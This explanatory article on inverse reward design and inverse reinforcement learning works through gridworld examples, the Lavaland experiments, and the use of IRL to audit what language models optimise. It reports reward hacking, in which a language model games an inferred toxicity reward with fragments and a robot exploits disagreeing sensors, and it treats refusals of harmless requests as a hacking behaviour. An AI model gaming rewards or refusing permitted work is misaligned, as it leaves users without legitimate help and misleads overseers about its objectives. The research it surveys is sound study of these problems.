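*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids repeated planning when learning from demonstrations by approximating a posterior over Q-values, which give the total reward an agent can expect after each action if it acts optimally from then on. Q-values determine the best behaviour, and an agent that knows how its world works can calculate the reward from them without planning. If an IRD agent similarly drew random Q-values instead of random proxies, most of the rewards it recovered would assign arbitrary values to individual cells. Alice could never have written those rewards, because she has only a few terrain weights to set.

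## How it relates to inverse reinforcement learning

MaxEnt-Z takes its normalising constant from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour. This works because an inverse reward design (IRD) agent also reasons about behaviour, by considering what a written reward would make a robot do in training. But IRL and IRD can lead to different conclusions about what a person wants, even when the behaviour is the same.

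### Learning a reward from behaviour

Suppose Alice doesn't write a reward. Instead, she takes the controls and drives Rob along the long route, and the agent has to infer what she wants from the drive.

Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two need the demonstrator's complete policy, and the third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories. Many rewards fit any given behaviour, so they suggest choosing one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. On Alice's map, lowering the grass weight increases the long route's advantage over the short one. If the agent considered grass weights from −9 to 0 and held her other weights fixed, this rule alone would pick −9, even if her true weight were −3.

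In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a posterior over rewards. Their likelihood for one action a in state s is

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R))

where Q* is the total reward the demonstrator can expect if she takes that action and acts optimally afterwards, and α expresses how far the agent trusts her to choose well. Suppose Alice's only real decision is at the fork between the two routes. Ignoring discounting, Q* is 4 for the long route, and for the short route it is 6 if her true grass weight is −1 and 0 if it is −4. With α = 1, the probability that she takes the long route is 0.119 in the first case and 0.982 in the second. Her drive therefore raises the posterior for −4 from 0.5 to 0.892, exactly as far as writing the −4 proxy did when β was 1.

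Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning needs neither a complete policy nor a perfect demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir tested it on random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states with two imperfect demonstrators. One had stopped learning a little short of the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies based on its estimates lost less reward. They also proved that an agent can minimise its expected loss by acting optimally for the posterior mean reward. An IRD agent that follows this rule can still drive through lava, and did so when its average lava weight was zero.

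In their derivation, the probability of each action has its own normalising constant, the sum of exp(αQ*) over the available actions. This constant depends on the reward, but their formula for the posterior absorbs it into an overall constant that cancels when the agent compares two rewards. Leaving it out would favour rewards that are high everywhere, just as leaving Z out of IRD does.

The maximum entropy distribution, which IRD uses as its agent model, also comes from IRL. Ziebart and colleagues look for the weights that make the demonstrated trajectories most probable. They adjust the weights in the direction of

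observed feature counts − expected feature counts under the current weights

and stop when the two match. With a linear reward, equal feature counts earn equal reward, so an agent that matches the demonstrator's counts does as well as she did, whatever her true weights are.

If Alice makes ten drives and takes the long route on nine, she crosses 0.2 cells of grass per drive on average. To match that average, the long route must have a probability of 0.9 and the other route 0.1, so the long route's reward must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2 points. With her other weights fixed, this gives a grass weight of −3.1. If she had taken the long route every time, no finite weight would match her average of zero, and the estimate would keep falling unless a prior or some other limit stopped it.

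Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles. Their road map had over 300,000 segments, and the reward had 22 features, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the other 7,403. On average, its most likely route matched 78.8 percent of the distance the driver covered. The figure was 77.3 percent for the action-by-action model that Ramachandran and Amir use, and 72.4 percent for the fastest route.

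### A written reward instead of a drive

An IRL agent observes what a person did, while an IRD agent observes a reward function the person wrote and works out the resulting behaviour by planning with that reward in the training environment M̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider the two methods complementary ways for people to communicate their goals.

The behaviour in IRD is therefore hypothetical, and nobody needs to have driven the long route. The rationality parameter also changes meaning, from how well Alice drives in IRL to how well she chooses rewards in IRD.

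Context is harder to recover in IRD than in IRL. A recorded drive usually comes with the map it took place on, but you can't tell from a list of weights which map the designer had in mind.

### Pretended demonstrations

MaxEnt-Z converts the written reward into behavior that IRL can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the agent first solves M̃ with Alice's proxy and records the expected feature counts φ̃. It then runs maximum entropy IRL as if it had seen β demonstrations with those counts.

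The algebra is short. Write Z_ξ(w) for the sum of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all trajectories. One demonstration with counts φ̃ has likelihood exp(w·φ̃) / Z_ξ(w), and β independent demonstrations multiply to give

[exp(w·φ̃) / Z_ξ(w)]^β = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z_ξ(w)^β

which is the MaxEnt-Z likelihood. The number of demonstrations doesn't have to be whole, so β = 0.5 means half a demonstration. The counts don't have to belong to any real trajectory either, because a noisy Rob's expected counts are averages over several.

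The more the agent trusts Alice as a designer, the more demonstrations it acts as if it has seen. Trusting her more in the exact model has a slightly different effect. Suppose she again chooses between grass weights of −1 and −4 on the two-route map, and writes −4. This time, the agent thinks her true weight is equally likely to be −3 or −4. Rob plans perfectly.

| β | Posterior for −4, exact IRD | Posterior for −4, MaxEnt-Z |
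|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.633 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.898 |

A very reliable designer would write −4 whether her true weight were −3 or −4, because the long route is best under either. Her choice therefore doesn't help the exact method distinguish the two. MaxEnt-Z instead treats the one reward she wrote as twenty drives by someone who still makes mistakes. With a true weight of −3, she would take the short route 12 percent of the time, so the probability of twenty long drives in a row would be only 8 percent. With a true weight of −4, it would be 70 percent. The agent therefore infers that she probably dislikes grass more strongly.

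### The boardwalk

A larger disagreement can arise when the map has a route that Alice could not ask for. Suppose her training map has a third route to the target, a boardwalk of three cells. The agent knows that her true weights for target, dirt and grass are 10, −1 and −4, but assigns equal probability to boardwalk weights of −1 and −4. Her software fixes the boardwalk weight at −4. She can set only the grass weight, to either −1 or −4, and she chooses −4.

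| Route | True reward if boardwalk is −1 | True reward if boardwalk is −4 | Can Alice's proxies select it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, six cells of dirt | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Short, two of dirt and two of grass | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Boardwalk, three cells | 7 | −2 | No |

The boardwalk route earns −2 under both proxies, so a perfect planner never takes it. With β = 1, Alice writes −4 for grass with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 0.982, whatever her true boardwalk weight is, so the posterior probability that this weight is −4 stays at 0.5 under IRD. If she expects the noisy Rob instead, that probability changes by less than 0.001.

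MaxEnt-Z compares the long route with everything Rob could have done:

P(long route | boardwalk −1) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰ + e⁷) = 0.047

P(long route | boardwalk −4) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰ + e⁻²) = 0.980

The posterior for −4 rises to 0.980 / (0.980 + 0.047) = 0.954. This would be right if Alice had driven Rob herself, because someone who hardly minded the boardwalk would probably have taken it. But she only wrote a reward, and couldn't have asked for the boardwalk, whatever she thought of it. Trusting her more makes the mistake worse. With β = 2, the agent updates as if it had seen two such drives, and the posterior rises to 0.998.

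The muddy route in the earlier example also misled MaxEnt-Z, but there the long route was better than the mud. Here the neglected route may be the best one on the map, so the error could lose Alice reward. Suppose a test map offers only the long route, worth 4 points, and a route across two cells of boardwalk, and Rob maximises expected reward. Under the IRD posterior, the average boardwalk weight is −2.5 and the boardwalk route is worth 5, so he takes it. Under MaxEnt-Z, the average is about −3.9 and the boardwalk route is worth only 2.3, so he takes the long route. That detour loses Alice 4 points if her true weight is −1, while crossing the boardwalk loses her 2 if it is −4. A worst-case planner would take the long route under either posterior, as long as its samples included −4.

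The disagreement disappears if Alice can also write one proxy that sends Rob over the boardwalk. Each proxy then leads to a different route, and exact IRD also gives 0.954. If she can write all four combinations of the grass and boardwalk weights, two of them send Rob over the boardwalk, and the IRD posterior rises to 0.976. So treating the proxy as a demonstration seems reasonable when a designer's rewards can produce nearly any sensible behaviour, but risky when she has only a few settings to adjust.

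### What each method asks of a person

In a workshop version of their paper, Ziebart and colleagues say that demonstrating good behaviour is often easier than tuning an agent's parameters. For example, their taxi drivers produced the data by doing their normal work, but few of them could have written down weights for 22 road features. The model also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes made of many short roads. A driver might never think to mention such a penalty.

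IRL requires someone who can perform the task, though. If Alice hates grass but is a clumsy driver who strays onto the short route once in ten drives, maximum entropy IRL still gives her a grass weight of −3.1. IRD avoids this because the behaviour comes from a planner. Alice only needs to recognise a good route when Rob takes one, and to adjust the reward weights until he does. In principle, she could design a reward for a robot arm she couldn't steer.

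Whether it is easier to demonstrate a behavior or to specify a reward for it depends on the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that acrobatic robot movements are easier to demonstrate than to describe with a reward. In the board game Go, winning is easy to define but very hard to reach from random play, so the program AlphaGo used human games to guide its early learning.

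Recognising good behaviour also takes time if every adjustment means retraining the robot. A designer who judges each terrain separately, as many of Booth and colleagues' experts did, may never check the route, whereas a demonstration at least shows a complete trajectory.

### Feedback as a choice

Demonstrations and written rewards both fit reward-rational choice, the framework for which Jeon and colleagues derived the exponential choice rule. The framework needs a set of options and a "grounding" function that maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. The rule then applies to the expected true reward of those trajectories.

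| Feedback | Options | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories she is shown | Itself |
| Proxy reward | Every proxy she could have written | The trajectories the robot would follow in training with that proxy |

In a comparison, the options are explicit because the person sees both trajectories. For a demonstration or a proxy, the agent has to assume what the options were. According to Jeon and colleagues, an implicit set lets a person choose from far more options than anyone could list for her, but the agent may get the set wrong. The agent gets it wrong in the boardwalk example, because MaxEnt-Z replaces the proxies Alice could have written with the trajectories she could have shown.

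An agent can also combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, as Ratner and colleagues did with several proxies, and each kind can have its own β. Suppose Alice's proxy leaves the posterior probability that the boardwalk weight is −4 at 0.5, and none of her other available proxies could reveal the weight. The agent can show her the long route and the three-cell boardwalk and ask which she prefers. With β = 1, the probability of −4 rises to 0.955 if she picks the long route and falls to 0.003 if she picks the boardwalk.

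An agent can also choose which kind of feedback to request by estimating how much it would learn from each. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best at first, when the agent knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate.

The same framework covers behaviour that people don't intend as feedback. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that she preferred it to stop. A person's choice of how to give feedback is also evidence of her preferences. If Alice could easily have driven Rob over the boardwalk but only wrote a reward, an agent might take this as a weak sign that the boardwalk doesn't matter much to her, but that inference needs another assumption about which options she considered.

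### Inferring what a language model optimises

Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a Markov decision process without a specified reward. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transitions are known exactly. But there is no simple rule for scoring how helpful an answer is. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward model to predict people's preferences and then train the language model to score well under it. Some researchers now apply IRL to the trained language model to find out what it learned to optimise.

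Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian IRL for this. They first trained language models to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the known reward. For each prompt, they then paired a completion from the trained model with one from the original. Their likelihood treats each pair as a comparison that the trained model's completion won:

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))))

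Here o⁺ and o⁻ are the two completions, φ gives numerical features of a text, θ holds the reward weights and α is a fixed scale. The formula is the exponential choice rule with two options. The pairs were split into five rounds, and the posterior from each round was used as the prior for the next.

The inferred reward ranked the pairs correctly 75 percent of the time for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and 77 percent for one with 8 billion. On the smaller model, Bou and colleagues found that the five rounds produced a far narrower posterior than a single round did, but with almost the same accuracy (75.2 percent, against 76.0). A narrow posterior can still be wrong, as it was in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments with linear rewards.

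A more demanding test was to train the original model on the inferred reward. When trained on the reward from the first round, the model hacked it by writing fragments such as "Edit. And" to avoid toxic words. It wrote fluently when trained on the rewards from rounds two to five, and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the real classifier. These runs used only the posterior mean, so the improvement must have come from a better average reward and not from the smaller uncertainty itself.

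The uncertainty was useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the variance of the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for its mean and less than 0.6 for the toxicity classifier. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and how far a text lies from the training data. Some of that is built in, because the variance of a linear reward grows as the features move away from their average. (Their introduction lists the 2017 IRD paper among methods that typically return a single reward estimate, but that paper also computes a posterior.)

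Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, go on to repair the model. Their method mixes one response from the RLHF-trained model with four from the original, and trains a neural network to pick out the odd one:

P(response i came from the trained model) = exp(R(i)) / Σ exp(R(j)), where the sum runs over the five responses

The network's score R becomes the inferred reward. Using a set of five responses avoids summing over every possible response, which would be as hard as computing Z.

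They tested the method against five known reward models, with Llama-2-7B as the original model. The rank correlation between the inferred and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, though the abstract gives only the highest figure. They also trained new models on the inferred rewards and had GPT-4 compare their outputs with those of the RLHF-trained models. The new models won between 45.8 and 49.2 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that the two did equally well.

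Beigi and colleagues then split the inferred reward into many features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input using only a few features. They flagged the features that contributed unusually strongly to the reward on known examples of reward hacking, such as padding an answer or refusing a harmless request. Penalising the flagged features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8 to 91.2 percent.

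Both projects infer what a trained model optimises, whereas IRD infers what the designer meant. These can differ completely. Suppose an IRL agent watches the literal Rob drive through two cells of lava on Alice's test map. If β = 1 and the agent starts out considering lava weights of 0 and −10 equally likely, it becomes almost certain that the weight is 0. That is the weight Rob optimises, but Alice's true weight is −10. An IRD agent that knows her training map would still give each weight a probability of 0.5.

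Likewise, if the toxicity classifier had a flaw, a perfect audit would recover it as part of the model's objective, but someone would still have to decide that it was a flaw. In *IR3*, that judgement comes from about 100 to 500 labelled examples of reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing these examples makes the method less useful against kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated. Alice, for instance, couldn't have supplied examples involving lava because she hadn't anticipated it.

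## The lava gridworld experiments

An agent with a posterior over true rewards still needs a rule for choosing a route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several rules before running their main experiments, which used a family of gridworlds they call Lavaland. The choice of rule substantially affected how often the robot drove into lava.

### Expected reward and the worst case

The usual rule is to maximise expected reward. With linear rewards, this is the same as planning with the posterior mean:

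E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ)

The spread of the posterior therefore has no effect on the agent's route.

Suppose a test map offers Rob a short route over two cells of dirt and one of lava, or a detour over six cells of dirt. Both routes end at the target, so its 10 points don't affect the comparison. Each dirt cell is worth −1, and Rob still considers lava weights of −5 and +5 equally likely.

| Agent | Lava weight it uses | Short route | Detour | Choice |
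|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0, from the proxy | −2 | −6 | Short route |
| Maximises expected reward | 0, the average | −2 | −6 | Short route |
| Plans for the worst case | −5 | −7 | −6 | Detour |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use worst-case planning. The agent draws samples w₁ to w_N from the posterior and picks the trajectory whose lowest score is highest:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

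In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell accepted that crossing the lava could be reasonable, since terrain Alice never considered might be a magic carpet that carries Rob straight to the gold. The argument for caution was that some failures are catastrophic, which the Gaussian prior in the experiments didn't reflect. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that heavier tails wouldn't help if they were symmetric. If lava is equally likely to be worth −100 or +100, its average value is still zero and Rob still crosses. A 5 percent chance of −100 and a 95 percent chance of 0 would lower the average to −5, and Rob would go around. Worst-case planning produces similar caution without anyone having to specify the shape of the bad tail, but it is a heuristic added to the Bayesian inference, not a result of it.

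The agent is more cautious when it uses more samples. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation relates the rule to Value-at-Risk, a financial measure based on a low percentile of the possible outcomes. The lowest of N random draws falls, on average, at the 1/(N + 1) point of the distribution, so more samples mean a lower percentile. If Rob's belief about lava is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the lowest of ten samples averages −3.1. The short route then scores about −5.1, and he typically crosses the lava. The lowest of a hundred samples averages −5.0, and he typically goes around. The 2017 paper doesn't report how many samples its planner used.

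Planning for the worst case is different from minimising variance, although people sometimes describe IRD's method as the second. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), for example, describes IRD's risk-averse policy as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled weights. If the samples put an unfamiliar terrain's reward anywhere between +5 and +50, a planner that minimised variance would avoid the terrain, but a worst-case planner would go straight to it.

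### One worst case for the route, or one for each step

The rule above finds a single worst sample for the whole trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a version that finds a worst sample separately for each state sₜ along the way:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σ min over i of wᵢ·φ(sₜ), where the sum runs over the steps of the trajectory

The two can disagree when a map has more than one unfamiliar terrain. Suppose the short route now crosses two cells of dirt, one of lava and one of ice, and Rob has drawn two samples.

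| Sample | Lava | Ice | Short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | +5 | −2 |
| B | +5 | −5 | −2 |

If Rob uses a single worst case for the whole route, the short route scores −2, which beats the detour's −6. If he uses a separate worst case for each step, he takes the lava weight from A and the ice weight from B, so the short route scores −12 and he chooses the detour.

The per-step version is also easier to plan with. It gives every cell one fixed, pessimistic reward, so the problem remains an ordinary MDP. In the other version, the worst sample depends on the whole route, so the reward no longer splits into separate amounts for each state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest solving that problem with linear programming.

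Taking the minimum at each step was substantially more robust than taking it over the whole route, and this choice had the biggest overall effect of any the researchers tried in the planner. They think this is because the agent has only a limited set of samples. The per-step rule needs each dangerous terrain to have a low weight in at least one sample, while the whole-route rule needs a single sample in which all of them have low weights.

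If lava and ice are each independently worth −5 or +5 with equal probability, Rob avoids the short route under the whole-route rule only when some sample has −5 for both. With five samples, he fails to draw one 24 percent of the time. Under the per-step rule, the two −5s can come from different samples, so he fails only 6 percent of the time. The gap widens as terrains are added. With five unfamiliar terrains and ten samples, there is a 73 percent chance that no sample has −5 for all five, but only a 0.5 percent chance that at least one terrain never gets a −5 in any sample.

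The per-step rule can also be too cautious, because it combines weights that can't all be true together. Suppose Rob has two grass sensors and knows from training that their weights add up to −4. A route crosses one cell that only the first sensor reads as grass and one that only the second does. The route's total is −4 whatever the individual weights are, so its value is certain. But if Rob's samples are (−4, 0) and (0, −4), the per-step rule scores each cell at −4, for a total of −8. He would then take a detour that scores −7 to avoid a route that is certain to score −4.

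### Why rewards need a reference point

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the first attempt at worst-case planning "totally failed" and it took a long time to find out why. The lowest score usually depended much more on arbitrary constants in the sampled rewards than on what the rewards implied about lava.

The target on Alice's map can act as such a constant. Training gives Rob no evidence of what it is worth, so its weight can differ widely from sample to sample. Suppose he draws these two:

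| Sample | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Target +20, lava −5 | 13 | 14 |
| Target +2, lava +5 | 5 | −4 |
| Lowest score | 5 | −4 |

Both lowest scores come from the second sample, because its target weight is small. The first sample, the only one in which lava is bad, doesn't affect the decision, so Rob crosses the lava. With enough samples, he would also draw one with a small target weight and a bad lava weight, and would go round. Maximising expected reward avoids the problem even with few samples, because each constant adds the same amount to the average score of every route.

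The remedy is to subtract a constant cᵢ from each sample's scores, so that the samples share a zero point:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over i of [wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ]

But the choice of zero point can change which route a worst-case agent picks, even if its beliefs stay the same. *Inverse Reward Design* points out in an appendix that if one of two options always scores zero, the agent picks it unless the other is better under every sample. Suppose Rob is on the map with one lava cell and scores both routes relative to the short one. The detour then scores 1 if lava is worth −5 and −9 if lava is worth +5. Its worst score is −9, so he drives through the lava. If he scores both routes relative to the detour instead, the short route's worst score is −1, so he takes the detour.

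Hadfield-Menell concluded in the interview that a designer has to specify what the agent should do when it doesn't know what to do. The designer does this by choosing a reference point, and the researchers tried three.

If the initial state is the reference, the cell Rob starts on has a reward of zero under every sample, so he tries to stay there when he is very unsure about everything else.

When the training feature counts are the reference, cᵢ is wᵢ·φ̃, the reward that the proxy's behaviour in training would earn under sample i. Rob then tries, when he is unsure, to reproduce the feature counts he would have had in training.

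The last option compares each trajectory with all the others Rob could take:

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ

Subtracting this constant turns a trajectory's reward into its log probability under the maximum entropy distribution. Rob then looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

The lava map shows how much the three can differ. Suppose Rob starts on dirt, uses one worst case for the whole route, and applies the last reference to the two test routes.

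| Reference | Short route, worst score | Detour, worst score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | −4 | 0 | Detour |
| Training feature counts | −1 | 0 | Detour |
| Other trajectories | −1.3 | −9.0 | Short route |

The detour has the same feature counts as Alice's training route, so it scores zero relative to that route under every sample. But relative to the other trajectories, it scores very badly in the sample where lava is worth +5, because almost nobody with that reward would go around the lava. If Rob uses the other trajectories as the reference, he therefore guards against missing something good as well as hitting something bad.

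The researchers tested all six combinations of two minimum rules and three references in the two simplest versions of Lavaland. Of the three references, the training feature counts worked best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since Rob could usually find a route like those he had in training even after lava appeared. They expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation. For example, if every route on a test map crossed something new, Rob would have no familiar route to take.

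*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) later offered a similar reference point. Its agent can optionally compare a policy's reward with the demonstrator's under each sampled reward function.

### Four versions of Lavaland

The four terrains in Lavaland are target, grass, dirt and lava, and Rob can move in four directions. His true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The researchers generated maps at random, with a preference for neighbouring cells of the same terrain and a penalty for departing from set terrain proportions. Training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. Test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass, which kept the ratio of dirt to grass the same.

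The simplest condition tests for negative side effects. Rob has a perfect indicator for each terrain, including lava, which appears only in the test. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that many published examples of side effects seem to have this structure. One can imagine a simpler environment where the harmful action wasn't possible and the written reward worked well. Other methods for avoiding side effects try to preserve the ability to undo changes. They would avoid lava if, for example, driving into it were irreversible, but not merely because the designer had left it out of her reward.

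Reward hacking gets its own condition, in which Rob has two sensors that each report target, grass or dirt. They always agree in training. In the test, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the proxy uses only the sensor that sees a target. (The 2017 paper describes the sensors the other way round in places, which would make the literal agent avoid these cells. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation has them in the order that makes sense.)

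With Alice's weights of +10 for the target and −3 for grass, the literal Rob values a cell where the sensors disagree at 10. But putting all the weight on the other sensor would produce the same training behaviour and make the cell worth −3. A worst-case planner that considers both possibilities prefers a cell that both sensors classify as the target, because it is worth 10 either way.

The other two conditions remove the convenient indicators. Each cell gives Rob 50 numbers, which the researchers draw from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. The hidden terrain type determines its mean and spread. No single number means "lava", and the designer forgets that lava might exist. She has in mind a value of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and there are two ways for her to turn these into a proxy:

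- In the raw-observations condition, she takes 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass cells and uses linear regression to find 50 weights that predict the values.
- In the classifier-features condition, she builds a classifier that labels each cell as one of the three known terrains, and puts the values directly on the labels.

Having many features helps IRD in the raw-observations condition. If we ignore the random variation within each terrain, the averages for target, dirt and grass fix at most three combinations of the 50 weights. At least 47 combinations remain free, and the reward for lava normally depends on some of them. The posterior can therefore contain rewards that penalise lava even though Rob has no lava detector. The earlier example with three colours left no combination free.

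### How often Rob touched lava

In the experiment, Rob either took the proxy literally or used IRD. When he used IRD, he approximated the normalising constant with either Sample-Z or MaxEnt-Z. The outcome was the share of test runs in which he touched a lava cell.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the results in a bar chart and in prose, but don't state the percentages. In the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions, the IRD agents touched lava less often than the literal agent. The results with raw observations were essentially the same, although Rob no longer had an indicator for lava. Classifier features were much harder for every method, including the literal one. The chart's vertical axis stops at 40 percent for the first two conditions and at 80 percent for the two with hidden terrain. The researchers don't discuss any difference between Sample-Z and MaxEnt-Z.

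The literal agent did worse with a classifier because the classifier has to give every lava cell one of three familiar labels, and there was a fairly good chance that it would label at least one lava cell "target", the most valuable label. For example, if a map of 100 cells had five lava cells, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of being labeled "target", at least one would be mislabeled this way on 67 percent of maps. Linear regression usually doesn't create isolated false targets, since it gives lava cells values that scatter around a common average.

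IRD has an additional difficulty with the classifier, because the behaviour it reasons about comes from planning on labels, while the rewards it considers are linear in the 50 raw numbers. The labels are a non-linear function of those numbers, so IRD has to find a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. Finding such a reward is considerably easier with raw observations, where the proxy is linear in the same 50 numbers. The classifier condition is a mild case of a true reward that lies outside the space the agent considers. It is the hardest condition but may also be the most realistic, since real designers often build rewards on top of classifiers, as Alice did in the original story.

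### Separating inference from caution

Unlike the IRD agents, the literal agent has no posterior and doesn't plan for the worst case, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to the results. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the related point that IRD outperformed the original reward "when using a selected MDP planning approach which avoids risks".

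An additional agent that used the IRD posterior but maximised expected reward would have helped separate the effects of inference and caution. In the side-effects condition, it would probably have behaved much like the literal agent, because the average lava weight stays at its prior value. The sensor condition could have turned out differently. If Rob is equally unsure which sensor matters, a disputed cell is worth (10 − 3) / 2 = 3.5 on average. Suppose the disputed cell is four cells of dirt nearer than the true target, and Rob only has time to reach one of the two. The literal Rob goes to the disputed cell, but a Rob who maximises expected reward goes to the true target, because it is still worth 10 − 4 = 6 after the extra distance. Inference alone can therefore prevent this kind of reward hacking, but avoiding lava also needs caution or a pessimistic prior.

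*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a comparison of this kind, although its agents learn from demonstrations. On 100 random gridworlds, the researchers took posteriors from three methods and planned with each in two ways, maximising either expected reward or the average reward over the worst tenth of the posterior (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, so much of each world was unfamiliar. The table scales true reward so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

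| Source of the posterior | Maximises expected reward | Maximises CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| MCMC, used as the reference | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| The paper's own approximation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| An older approximation | −22.2 | 36.7 |

Caution made almost no difference with the best posterior and slightly reduced performance with the second. It helped greatly with the older approximation, which was badly overconfident, with 90 percent intervals that contained the true reward only 52 percent of the time. This fits the earlier finding that the more conservative per-step rule worked better with approximate inference. Some of the benefit of caution in Lavaland may also have come from compensating for a rough posterior.

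The Lavaland measure also leaves out the reward lost through caution. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score by never touching lava, but it would never reach the target. On the map with one lava cell, going round earns Alice 6 points more than crossing if the true lava weight is −10, and 4 points less if the unfamiliar terrain is harmless and worth 0. If these were the only two possibilities, always going round would give a higher average reward only if more than 40 percent of unfamiliar terrain was dangerous. Reporting the total true reward would have shown whether the IRD agents' detours were worthwhile.

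The choice of planner may also have inflated the first two results. The researchers picked the minimum rule and the reference point that worked best in the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions, then reported the main results for those same conditions. The hidden-terrain conditions are a fairer test because the researchers didn't use them to make that choice. The paper doesn't say how many runs each bar represents. It also doesn't explain the error bars, although a reviewer asked what they meant.

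In the first two of the four conditions, the researchers drew the proxy reward at random, and in the other two they fixed its values themselves. So the experiments show what an agent does with a proxy that omits lava, but they don't test whether designers choose proxies as the observation model assumes. Another reviewer called the environments "simple toy MDPs" and wanted to see a real-world problem with a reward from a human.

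### The unforeseen pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, such as a giant pot of gold. If a cell of gold lay on the short route instead of lava, and gold had never appeared in training, Rob would have the same beliefs about it as about lava and would go around it. He would do this even if the gold were worth 50 points to Alice, because he could not learn its value from her proxy.

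Brown and colleagues use the lava example to argue that planning purely for the worst case is too conservative. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but a vacuuming robot doesn't need to worry as much about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. They let the designer set the balance with a number λ between 0 and 1:

maximise λ × expected reward + (1 − λ) × CVaR

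The short route over one cell of lava has an expected reward of −2 and a CVaR of −7, as long as the tail covers no more than half of the posterior. The detour scores −6 on both. Rob therefore crosses when −2λ − 7(1 − λ) is above −6, or when λ is above 0.2. Changing λ makes him more or less cautious, but he still treats gold and lava alike because he has the same beliefs about both.

To treat them differently, Rob needs more information, and the obvious source is Alice. If he could ask her about the new terrain before choosing, he would go round it for −6 when its weight was −5 and cross it for +3 when its weight was +5, an average of −1.5. Without asking, a Rob who maximises expected reward averages −2, and one who plans for the worst case always gets −6. Asking therefore helps the cautious robot much more, raising its average by 4.5 points compared with half a point for the other.

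## Tests with human and simulated designers

In the Lavaland experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxies at random or set their values themselves, so the results didn't show how well the method works with rewards that people choose. Three later studies, from 2018 to 2021, used people or simulated designers. In all three, the agents planned with the posterior mean instead of the worst case, so any gain over the literal agent must have come from the inference, not from added caution.

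### People with sliders

When a designer tunes one reward for several environments, a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues avoid this by having the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combining the rewards. Unlike in normal practice, the designer works on one environment at a time and the robot doesn't optimise her rewards as written. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers added a condition in which people wrote a single reward for all the environments and IRD reinterpreted it.

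The researchers recruited 30 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw five gridworld maps, none of which contained every terrain. The researchers showed participants the route that a hidden true reward would produce on each map, and asked them to set the terrain weights with sliders so that the robot would take it. They then measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible route, on 100 new random maps.

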